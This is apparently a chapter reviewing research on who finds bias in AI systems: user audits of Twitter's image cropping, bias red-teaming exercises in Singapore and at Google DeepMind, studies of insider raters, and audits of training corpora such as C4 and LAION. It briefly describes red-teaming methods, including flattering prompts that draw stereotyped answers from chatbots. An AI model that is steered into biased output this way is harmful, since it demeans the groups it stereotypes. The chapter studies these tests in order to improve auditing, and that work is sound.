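Organisations that find an error may keep it to themselves, as the British authorities did for over a year with the police face-search results. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November study by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), checked what companies listed on American stock markets had disclosed about the risks of their AI. These companies must file regular reports describing the risks that matter to investors, and may be liable for misleading statements.

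The researchers gathered 9,001 harmful AI incidents from three public databases and used language models to sort the incidents and company filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. In another 5%, it mentioned the risk only afterwards. Companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings, a count that excludes statements made elsewhere, such as an apology to the press.

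Most of the incidents in the study did not involve discrimination. In 82 of those that did, the company had not disclosed the risk beforehand, and it disclosed the risk afterwards in only one of those 82. Among incidents in which discriminatory or toxic output caused non-economic harm to a social group, the share with no disclosure fell from 85% (120 of 141) before 2024 to 3% (2 of 62) since then.

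Large companies can therefore no longer easily claim that biased output in general is unforeseeable. But a warning to investors doesn't show that a company tested for a particular error or knew which group it would affect. Almost half of the valid matches between incidents and earlier warnings relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A missing warning is equally hard to interpret, because a company may leave a known error out of its filings if it considers the error too minor to interest investors.

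## Studies of who finds the errors

Researchers often recommend that companies looking for group-disparate errors ask insiders, people with first-hand knowledge of the affected group, language, culture or profession, arguing that they find errors others miss. This argument combines four separate claims: insiders may know what to try, may recognise an output as wrong when an outsider would accept it, may judge the same output as more harmful, and, if they are engineers, may build less biased systems.

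If insiders are better only at recognising errors, a company can generate outputs itself and pay a few insiders to read them. But if insiders are better at knowing what to try, they need to explore the system themselves before anyone writes a list of tests.

### Knowing what to try

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected 15 cases in which users noticed a problem with an algorithm and looked into it. They argue that builders can't foresee every setting in which people will use a system, and give an example from interviews by Holstein and colleagues. A team had spent months removing gender and racial biases from image-captioning software, but learned only after the release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

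Shen and colleagues started with famous cases and searched the news and social media for more, so their collection leaves out errors that no user noticed. Several of the people who started these investigations were also experts. Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, saw an advertisement that linked her name to an arrest record, then used her research skills to run a formal study of such advertisements.

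DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, interviewed 23 people while they looked for biased results on Google Images. Participants then kept a diary for two weeks and submitted 160 reports of possible harm, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Eleven of the 23 drew on their own identity. One woman, who described herself as plus-size, noticed that pictures of a "group of people" showed few bodies like hers.

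Participants also got ideas for searches from second-hand knowledge. Eleven mentioned friends, partners or relatives, and twelve mentioned news or other media. One searched for "gamer" because her partner played video games and they had talked about how few women did. Another searched for "maid" because of a film about Black domestic workers. People who know insiders well or have read about their experiences may therefore share some of their advantage.

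Some participants searched for a term because they expected a bias, then concluded with little evidence that they had found it. Only 84 of the 160 reports gave any sign that an algorithm was responsible. Most of the examples concern who appears in pictures, which is more a matter of stereotyping than of error.

### Twitter's image cropping

The best-known investigation by users began in September 2020 and concerned how Twitter cropped its previews of large pictures. A neural network predicted the saliency of each point in a picture, meaning how likely people are to look at it, and the program cropped around the point with the highest score.

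Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom's software did not recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two halves, and the preview still showed only him.

Other users, without access to the code, then came up with their own versions of the paired-input test. One made a long picture with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the cause might be the tie colors, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Users also varied the background and the contrast, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

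One user pointed out at the time that a few striking pictures can't establish a general preference, so another user ran 92 trials with lighter- and darker-skinned faces from a standard research collection. The margin of error for that many trials is about ten percentage points, so a program that chose the lighter face 55% of the time would be hard to distinguish from one that chose at random.

Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, three employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), reported that the company had tested again and found systematic disparities by race and gender. They also identified a cause unrelated to the training data. If the network gives one face a score of 0.51 and another 0.50, the preview shows only the first. A slight but consistent difference in scores can therefore crop one group out of most pictures that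 also show another. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest score.

Twitter's researchers concluded that better statistics could not solve the whole problem. Even a program that favoured no group would sometimes crop a woman's picture to her body, and users still could not choose how they appeared. The researchers recommended dropping automatic cropping, and in May 2021 Twitter let people post pictures of standard proportions without it.

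The same year, Twitter held a bias bounty, a public competition to find harmful biases, at the DEF CON hacker conference. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) describe it as the software industry's first in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*. Twitter published the cropping code and invited anyone to submit an assessment, so entrants could run thousands of pictures through the program instead of posting them one at a time. The company's researchers acknowledged when discussing the results that September that a professional audit can't foresee every problem, which users had already shown with far less access.

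The story supports the claim that users find errors that builders miss, but it is weaker evidence that members of the disadvantaged group in particular find them. Madland did not belong to that group. He noticed the crop because he was already writing about a similar fault that affected his colleague.

An insider's complaint can also have no effect. In January 2019, a user pointed out that a Twitter preview of two women and two men cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Few people joined in, and Twitter changed nothing. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter protests may have made people more willing to pursue the racial case in 2020, but they leave the question open.

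### Fifty-four experts in Singapore

Organisers can also recruit insiders in advance. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries for an exercise described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, but these testers had to write as ordinary users would, without tricks. They tested four language models once in English and once in a language of their region, and the organisers hid the models' names from them.

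Before the event, the experts listed the biases that mattered most in their own countries. Those from India added caste, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. A test designed around American categories could easily miss both. The experts then flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Flattering questions worked well at eliciting biased responses. For example, a model that might refuse to name the Korean province with the ugliest people would name the one with the prettiest.

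Of the accepted cases, 86.1% took only one prompt. Users can therefore run into such answers without trying hard, but the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts produce them. Testers also had a reason to avoid long conversations, because the scoring rewarded single prompts, which IMDA wanted to turn into automatic tests later.

The regional languages accounted for 69.4% of accepted cases. IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards may be weaker in those languages, but acknowledges that the testers' command of each language also affected the split. A Thai linguist may be better at writing revealing questions in Thai than in English. Having the same bilingual testers submit each prompt in both languages would help separate the two explanations.

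The exercise had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how many of the 1,335 cases only insiders would have found. In an online follow-up that December, 308 people flagged 3,104 responses, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them. The acceptance rate was 61%, compared with 60% for the experts. This is weak evidence that members of the public can flag such cases as reliably as specialists, but these participants, like the experts, came from the region, and they worked under different conditions.

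Many accepted cases, such as the answers about the prettiest people, are stereotypes rather than errors. But the testers also asked which Chinese city is the richest, and that question can have a correct answer even if it reinforces a prejudice.

### Insiders and outsiders given the same task

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared members of a targeted group with other people, which the Singapore exercise did not do. In 8,360 conversations, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break rules, including bans on hate speech and stereotypes. When the task was to provoke such content about a particular group, the researchers planned for members of that group to make half of the attempts. They found no significant difference in how often members and non-members succeeded.

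This is evidence against a general advantage for insiders, but the instructions removed one way insiders could have helped. The instructions told every tester which group to target, by race, gender or both, so someone who would never have thought of testing for stereotypes about Hispanic women got the idea from them. The prejudices were also widely known, unlike prejudice against graduates of particular Korean universities, which an American tester would probably not think of.

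In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this prejudice in South Korea, where many people look down on those who attended universities outside the Seoul area, assuming that anyone able enough would have gone to the capital. They asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to provoke biased answers from chatbots, and found that the participants turned their experiences of discrimination into testing strategies. The study had no comparison group of people who were not targets of the stereotype.

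A future comparison of insiders and outsiders would need many more than 20 people. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a 2026 study of 71 students from one university course, participants varied widely in their success at making a model fail. With differences that large, a small group of insiders could do better or worse than a small group of outsiders by chance.

### Recognising a wrong output

Professional knowledge can reveal errors in a model that seems to work well. In 2020, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a well-known example, a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to release the air trapped around the lung. Many of the X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" showed patients who already had a drain, and the model had come to rely on the drain.

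A patient gets a drain only after a doctor has found the problem, so the model could score well on a test set full of treated patients and still miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis. An engineer can see the drain as clearly as a radiologist can, but has to know what it is for to realise that it makes the test results misleading. The drain is a spurious cue, as gender was for the depression detectors, although treated and untreated patients are not demographic groups.

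In this case, the relevant knowledge came from medical training rather than from belonging to the affected group. A patient with a collapsed lung would have had no reason to suspect the model. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

The clearest examples involve language. In one example collected by Shen and colleagues, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. Because the English was fluent, a reader who didn't know Persian would have seen no sign of the error. The Israeli police who acted on Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" likewise saw no sign of one.

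Recognising an omission also takes knowledge. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked ChatGPT about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawai'i. It answered that Hawaiians welcomed him at first, that tensions grew, and that his visit ended tragically with his death. It did not mention that Cook had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief, or that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. Nothing in the answer is plainly false, so checking each sentence against an encyclopedia would not reveal the omissions.

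Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school teachers on the island of O'ahu, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. The teachers wanted tools that identify the sources behind an answer, distinguish Western from Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag doubtful passages. Because Hawaiians judge knowledge partly by where it comes from, they also wanted to trace a source's genealogy, the line of people through whom the knowledge had passed, which an ordinary list of web links would not show. The workshops produced designs and did not measure how many errors the teachers could catch, so they are better evidence of what insiders need than of how well insiders find errors.

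### Judging harm

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether raters judge conversations differently when they belong to the group under attack. These raters said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers give the combined rate for raters outside the group as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the separate figures for hate speech and stereotypes are safer to use.

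Insider raters more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had written. A company that used only insiders might therefore miss some valid objections.

*Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 2,179 people in the United States. Each participant rated how harmful several pages of image search results were. One page showed only men as professors or only white men as doctors, another showed only heterosexual weddings or couples, and a third showed only white babies or only white male chief executives. The table gives the share of people who rated each page as at least somewhat harmful. "Yes" means the person belonged to a marginalised gender,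 sexual orientation or race.

| Search results | Gender: yes | Gender: no | Orientation: yes | Orientation: no | Race: yes | Race: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors or doctors | 69.1% | 45.2% | 67.1% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| Weddings or couples | 41.6% | 23.5% | 47.2% | 27.7% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| Babies or chief executives | 74.5% | 56.0% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 66.2% |

Women, people of other marginalised genders and people of marginalised sexual orientations gave higher ratings on every page. These differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how often people had experienced discrimination. For race, the adjusted difference was significant only for weddings and couples, where people of marginalised races gave lower ratings.

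The pages for babies and chief executives are the fairest test for race, because they left out everyone who wasn't white. Even there, participants of marginalised races did not give higher ratings. Kingsley and colleagues speculate that wide media coverage of racism may have made people of every race alert to it. In their comments, some participants excused a page for leaving out same-sex couples because it showed couples of several races.

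People who had experienced more discrimination in daily life gave higher ratings, as did those with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that companies could recruit such "allies" to share the work.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which measured how people rated harm, not whether they would discover it. The researchers chose the pages and showed them to everyone, so nobody had to think of searching for "doctor" or notice the problem during ordinary use. A higher rating also isn't necessarily more accurate, since there is no correct level of harm to compare it with. The results show that a panel's ratings can depend on who is on it, which matters most when a company uses those ratings to decide what to fix first.

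### Building the system

People often propose hiring more diverse engineers as a remedy for biased software. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested whether engineers from underrepresented groups write less biased code. About 400 engineers, most of them on a university training course, each built a model to predict adults' mathematics test scores from the kind of information found in a job application. Each model then predicted scores for 20,000 new people, and the researchers compared the roughly 8.2 million predictions with the real scores. They also ran paired-input tests on gender.

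The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it were not a representative selection
- representative training data
- the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Engineers who received better data also worked longer and responded more to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate by making them less erratic, but did not reduce bias. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

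The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also found no such evidence for engineers who scored low on a psychological test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. Women were 29% of the engineers, so the result is fairly informative about them. Only about 5% of the engineers, perhaps 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to conclude much about them.

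The task also gave insiders little chance to use what they knew, because everyone had to predict the same test score from the data provided. In a real project, an engineer might object that cost is a poor measure of illness or ask why the photographs include so few dark-skinned people. The experiment can't show whether insiders raise such objections more often.

Diversity did help in another way. The errors of two male engineers' models tended to coincide, whereas those of a man's and a woman's were uncorrelated, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair cancelled more of the error. If two models have errors of the same typical size s, and their errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

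s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Suppose s is 10 points. Averaging reduces the typical error only to 9.5 points if r is 0.8, but to 7.1 if r is 0. This reduction doesn't require either engineer to be less biased than the other. But averaging can't remove a mistake that both models share. If flawed data lead both to underestimate women by five points, their average will too.

### The cost to insiders

Finding offensive outputs can be unpleasant, especially for people the outputs insult. Kim and colleagues screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven people and gave them information about counselling. The 20 who took part still experienced stress, and some came to think worse of their own group. They also felt empowered by protecting others from the same treatment. Each was paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

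Most users who report errors receive nothing. Participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues could earn up to $75 for an interview, six diary reports and a workshop, but the people who tested Twitter's cropping worked for free. Teachers in Hawai'i would have to check AI answers on top of their ordinary work, which could use up the time AI was supposed to save them. Zhao and colleagues add that Indigenous communities may be reluctant to share cultural knowledge that a company could use to train its models without giving anything back.

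Taking part can also teach people what to look for. In *WeAudit*, a 2025 study of a tool for auditing image generators, 17 participants answered a survey four months after their session. Fifteen said the session had changed their awareness of how such systems can cause harm, and about half said they had since looked for problems in daily life. Those who replied may have been the most interested participants.

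### When insiders disagree

Insiders disagree with one another. When participants in DeVos and colleagues' study searched for "beautiful woman", one thought every race was represented, while others saw hardly anyone with darker skin. Another didn't mind that all the women wore make-up, because she felt women should. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that users can reveal harms that audits overlook, but that they often disagree and rely on mistaken ideas of how algorithms work. In Singapore, annotators rejected about two in five of the responses that the experts had flagged.

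A majority vote can discard the objection of the only rater who understood an insult. Weidinger and colleagues instead asked two raters to explain their ratings. If the ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale, a third rater read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. This takes more time than a vote, but it shows whether the raters disagreed about the harm or only understood the instructions differently. Some, for example, disagreed about whether a stereotype in a fictional story counted.

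### What companies do with the reports

A correct report may achieve nothing unless many people repeat it. Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about Twitter's cropping, posted over ten weeks, and found that the great majority of users had posted only once. Many of the tweets contained no tests and only expressed anger or passed the news on. The researchers think these were especially important in getting a response. Users in the study by DeVos and colleagues held a similar view. One said that reporting harmful posts to Facebook or Instagram "still doesn't go anywhere", and another would rather have told a news agency than the developers.

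The publicity an accusation gets is a poor guide to whether it is right. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertisements. The accusation was widely covered and led to many lawsuits, but they failed for lack of evidence. By contrast, users of Booking.com showed that the site never gave a hotel less than 2.5 out of 10, even if a guest chose the worst option for everything. Hardly anyone outside the site noticed, though it eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

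The Apple Card case is less clear-cut. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others told similar stories, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation within days. About a year and a half later it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. Critics replied that the regulator's method fell short of a modern audit. The couples who complained could compare only their own two limits, so they could not tell whether the card discriminated.

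A company may do little to fix an error when it is under little pressure. Around May 2020, users began to complain that Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs in the style of old European paintings, turned people of colour white. In the app's description, the developer apologised for training the AI mostly on portraits of Europeans and promised to fix this "soon". The problem remained when Li and colleagues published their study in 2023.

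## Auditing training data by counting and reading

Auditors can examine training data before anyone trains a model on it, whereas users can find a system's errors only once the system exists. Auditors establish where the data came from, count who is in it, read samples, check the labels, and compare what the filters kept with what they removed.

### Where the data came from

Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so auditors rely on indirect evidence of authorship. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of 365 million English documents from a 2019 copy of the web. C4's largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so translation software probably produced some of the English text.

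They also located the servers behind 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that just over half were in the United States. For every 10,000 pages on American servers, there were about 340 in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although these four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. But a Nigerian newspaper can rent a server in Virginia, so the figures may understate how much Nigerians wrote.

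*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) instead used what websites say about their creators. The researchers collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and used software that recognises place names to assign 63% of them to a country. Country codes in web addresses, such as .uk, would have identified only 10%. The researchers checked 200 pages by hand and estimated that 91% of the country labels were correct. They didn't try to infer race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

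Image collections can be just as lopsided. ImageNet, for example, is skewed towards the United States. Collections can also change after their release. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, contains the pictures' web addresses rather than the pictures themselves. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 9% of the pictures had become unavailable by September 2022. An auditor who downloads the collection now will therefore not see exactly what earlier models were trained on.

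### Counting who is in it

Counting is simple if the data already have group labels. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, audited five collections of face photographs using two scores. The first measures whether the expected categories are present at all, and the second measures how evenly people are spread over combinations of age, gender and race:

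inclusivity = (share of age bands present + share of genders present + share of races present) ÷ 3

diversity = size of the smallest combination ÷ size of the largest

Suppose a collection covers 9 of 10 age bands, 2 of 3 genders and all 9 racial categories. Its inclusivity is (0.9 + 0.67 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.86. If the largest combination has 2,000 people and the smallest has 20, its diversity is 0.01. A single empty combination reduces diversity to zero, no matter how evenly people are spread across the others.

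Bahiru and colleagues then trained the same kind of gender classifier on the two most balanced of the five collections, UTKFace and FairFace, and on a more balanced one they had assembled. The table shows the share of women each classifier recognised as women.

| | UTKFace | FairFace | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
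| Gap in percentage points | 28.0 | 14.2 | 6.4 |

The gap narrowed mainly because the classifier improved on Black women, though it also got slightly worse on white women. The researchers appear to have tested each classifier on photographs from its own collection, so some of the difference may come from the test photographs. Their count is also hard to reconcile with their results, because they say UTKFace and FairFace lack Southeast Asian people but report how well the classifiers trained on both did on Southeast Asian faces.

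Most large collections have no group labels, so auditors train a classifier to predict them. When a group is small, the images wrongly assigned to it can outnumber those correctly assigned. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs show people with dark skin, and the classifier identifies 90% of them but also wrongly labels 5% of the other 9,500 as dark-skinned. It will count 450 + 475 = 925 photographs of people with dark skin, almost twice the true number, and more than half of them will be mislabeled.

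Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, measured such errors on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities. Three people without specialist training labelled the skin type of every face on the Fitzpatrick scale. They rarely agreed on the two middle types, so the researchers merged them. A classifier trained on some of these labels matched the remaining labels for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the celebrities. An existing program for guessing gender was right for about 94% of the generated faces and about 97% of the celebrities.

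Auditors can instead calculate skin tone directly from the picture, using an angle based on lightness (L) and a number for how yellow or blue the skin looks (b):

angle = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b)

A face with a lightness of 70 and a b of 20 has an angle of 45 degrees. If dimmer light reduces the lightness to 60 and b stays the same, the angle falls to about 27 degrees, as if the person had darker skin. Lafargue and colleagues found that the angle falls as the Fitzpatrick type rises, but that the same angle can occur in several types.

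They therefore built the classifier's errors into their statistical tests. If 5% of the people the classifier labels as women are really men, the auditor switches a random 5% of those labels, tests for an imbalance, repeats this many times and takes the median p-value. In 135 tests of whether a collection had the expected mix of people, this correction raised the number that found no significant imbalance from 6 to 20. It makes false alarms less likely, but the auditor also misses more real imbalances. The researchers accept this because they don't want false alarms to discourage people from using the method.

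### Two hundred million people in LAION

Girrbach and colleagues automatically labelled all of LAION-400M that they could still download. They used a detection program to draw a box around every person, then discarded boxes too small to judge. That left 199,931,986 people in about 108 million pictures. Of 200 pictures checked by hand, 82.5% had correct boxes, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

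To label perceived gender and race, the researchers had three AI models label a sample of the pictures, then trained a classifier mostly on those where all three agreed. The classifier matched the models' gender labels on 97.2% of test pictures and their race labels on 87.4%. But the test pictures came from the same selection, which left out most of the difficult cases, so these figures probably overstate how well the classifier performs.

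Two people then labelled 648 pictures independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For race, the average kappa between the classifier and the two human labelers was 0.638, and between the two labelers it was 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with the labelers almost as well as they agreed with each other, but all the labels were assigned without information about how the people in the pictures describe themselves. Disagreements were common over whether someone was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over whether someone was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

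Even imperfect labels can reveal patterns that no one could find by looking through 400 million pictures. Girrbach and colleagues found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared more often than expected with crime-related or negative content. They also counted how often women and men appeared with different categories of words in the captions. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION-400M. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that changing the pictures would remove that much of the bias.

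### Counting African American Language

The most thorough audit of how dialect appears in pretraining text is *Data Caricatures*, by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025). They searched 12 mostly English pretraining corpora for African American Language (AAL), using a classifier that other researchers had developed on tweets. They counted a document as AAL if the classifier rated AAL the most likely of several language varieties. They searched only a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest corpora. The table shows five of the corpora and a variant of C4.

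| Corpus | Share of documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, with little filtering | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu, educational text only | 0.0009% |

The researchers treated FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because its strict selection of educational text excludes most everyday language. Even the highest share is tiny compared with the Black share of the American population, about 14%, though that figure isn't a target, since many Black Americans don't speak AAL and those who do may not write in it. But AAL's share differs about 25-fold between RedPajama and RedPajama-v2, which suggests that developers' choices of sources and filters strongly affect how much AAL a corpus contains.

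### Reading samples

Reading can reveal problems that counting would miss. Deas and colleagues hired three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics or language technology, who together judged 1,054 of the C4 texts. The table shows how often they found recognisable features of AAL.

| Classifier's score for AAL | Documents in C4 | Share with AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
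| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was right less often as its confidence rose. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. These lists contain words typical of AAL tweets but no AAL sentences. Only about 42% of documents across all five bands contained AAL, after weighting each band by its number of documents.

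The counts in the previous table are therefore unreliable. If the classifier is wrong this often throughout C4, the true share of AAL is well below 0.07%. But it could also have missed AAL in documents it classified as something else. The annotators read none of those documents, nor any of the C4 documents in the count that scored below 0.5, which made up about four fifths of it. AAL would still be rare even if the counts were far too high or too low, but they are not reliable enough to give a precise percentage.

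The annotators also judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features unlikely to be by a native speaker, mostly because the texts didn't seem to be written by a human. Others were companies' advertisements, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". One was in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAL. A model trained on such texts will learn AAL partly from imitations.

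Song lyrics were another source. About 12% of the documents classified as AAL in C4 shared a sequence of at least eight tokens (words or word fragments) with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. The researchers consider this an underestimate because their collection was incomplete and spellings vary. But an everyday phrase of eight tokens could also match by coincidence.

The annotators judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These figures deserve less weight than the others because the annotators agreed well on whether a text contained AAL (kappa 0.75), but hardly at all on whether it was inappropriate (0.19) or reinforced stereotypes (−0.02). The researchers deliberately left these terms undefined to capture personal views, but three people's views can't represent those of all AAL speakers.

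C4 is too large for anyone to read in full, so Dodge and colleagues also used a computer to count positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnic groups. Of the words counted near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model trained partly on C4 showed the same pattern when asked which of two people was, for instance, a bad driver. C4's articles from Al Jazeera showed no such difference, so the choice of sources affects the association. Word counts can't distinguish negative words in a prejudiced article from those in a report about a war.

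### Offensive categories

Some of ImageNet's worst problems were in its list of categories, which is short enough to read in full. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), a team that included ImageNet's creators, reviewed its 2,832 categories of people. They removed 1,593 as unsafe because the word was a slur or could be offensive in some contexts. They found that people could readily picture only 158 of the other 1,239. When a category is hard to picture, such as "philanthropist", a labeller may guess from someone's clothes or skin.

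LAION has no such list, because its labels are captions from the web, some of which call Black people gorillas. Girrbach and colleagues summarise earlier audits that found considerable hateful text in LAION's captions and stronger racial stereotypes in models trained on its larger collections. In December 2023, LAION withdrew its collections after a Stanford audit found links to images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, it released a new version without 2,236 suspect links. This removed illegal material but did not address the associations between race and crime that Girrbach and colleagues found.

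### Checking the labels

To check labels, an auditor can give the same items to several people and see where they disagree. Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had at least three people rate whether each of several hundred computer-written texts was toxic. The raters had detailed instructions and about an hour of training, but their agreement was only moderate (0.49 on a scale like kappa's). The paper notes that people perceive sarcasm and political discontent differently.

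Agreement doesn't prove that labels are right either. Annotators who don't know AAL can all call the same harmless tweet offensive. Sap and colleagues found that ratings changed when people learned the writer's likely dialect. An audit should therefore record who the annotators were as well as how often they agreed.

Rechecking every label is expensive, so auditors can use a model to choose which ones to recheck. They divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeat this for every part, then have people review the items where the model's confident prediction differs from the recorded label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied this method to ten widely used test sets, and people confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of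 the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in one part of ImageNet.

The method works best for scattered mistakes. If one group's labels are often wrong in the same way, as in Stanley and colleagues' breast X-ray experiment, the model can learn the mistake, and its predictions will then match the wrong labels. Finding these errors requires a second source of truth, such as a biopsy, or annotators who know the group.

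### Comparing what filters kept and removed

C4's creators discarded most of the English text they started with, partly by using a blocklist that removed any document containing a word from a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter, compared the two versions, and found that the blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. It disproportionately removed text in AAL and text about gay and transgender people.

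Deas and colleagues classified 447,032 documents as AAL in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 in C4 itself, so the blocklist removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. Many of the documents classified as AAL weren't really AAL, so some of the difference may come from lists of rap songs with swear words in their titles. The blocklist also changed the mix of AAL features. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but not after.

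Many newer filters are classifiers that score a document's language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on 235,490 web texts classified as AAL and an equal number classified as white mainstream English. Thirteen gave the AAL texts lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. But they chose the AAL texts with the same faulty classifier, keeping those that scored at least 0.8. In C4, fewer than a third of such texts had contained AAL. If the same was true here, the filters may partly have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, which a quality filter should reject.

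A second test avoided this problem by using transcripts of interviews with AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than both hip-hop lyrics and tweets classified as AAL. This suggests that many filters respond to swearing, spelling or format at least as much as to AAL grammar. A test that paired the same content in both dialects would separate these causes. Transcripts of everyday AAL are also scarce online, so a better filter could restore only some of the missing AAL text.

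Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters separately on their 10.3 million websites. A widely copied set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. Shops' pages often consist of product names and pictures, which break the rules. Classifiers trained to recognise "quality" favoured pages that resembled their training examples. One classifier, trained on pages that Reddit users linked to, ranked game developers' pages highly and home inspectors' pages poorly. Sites by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

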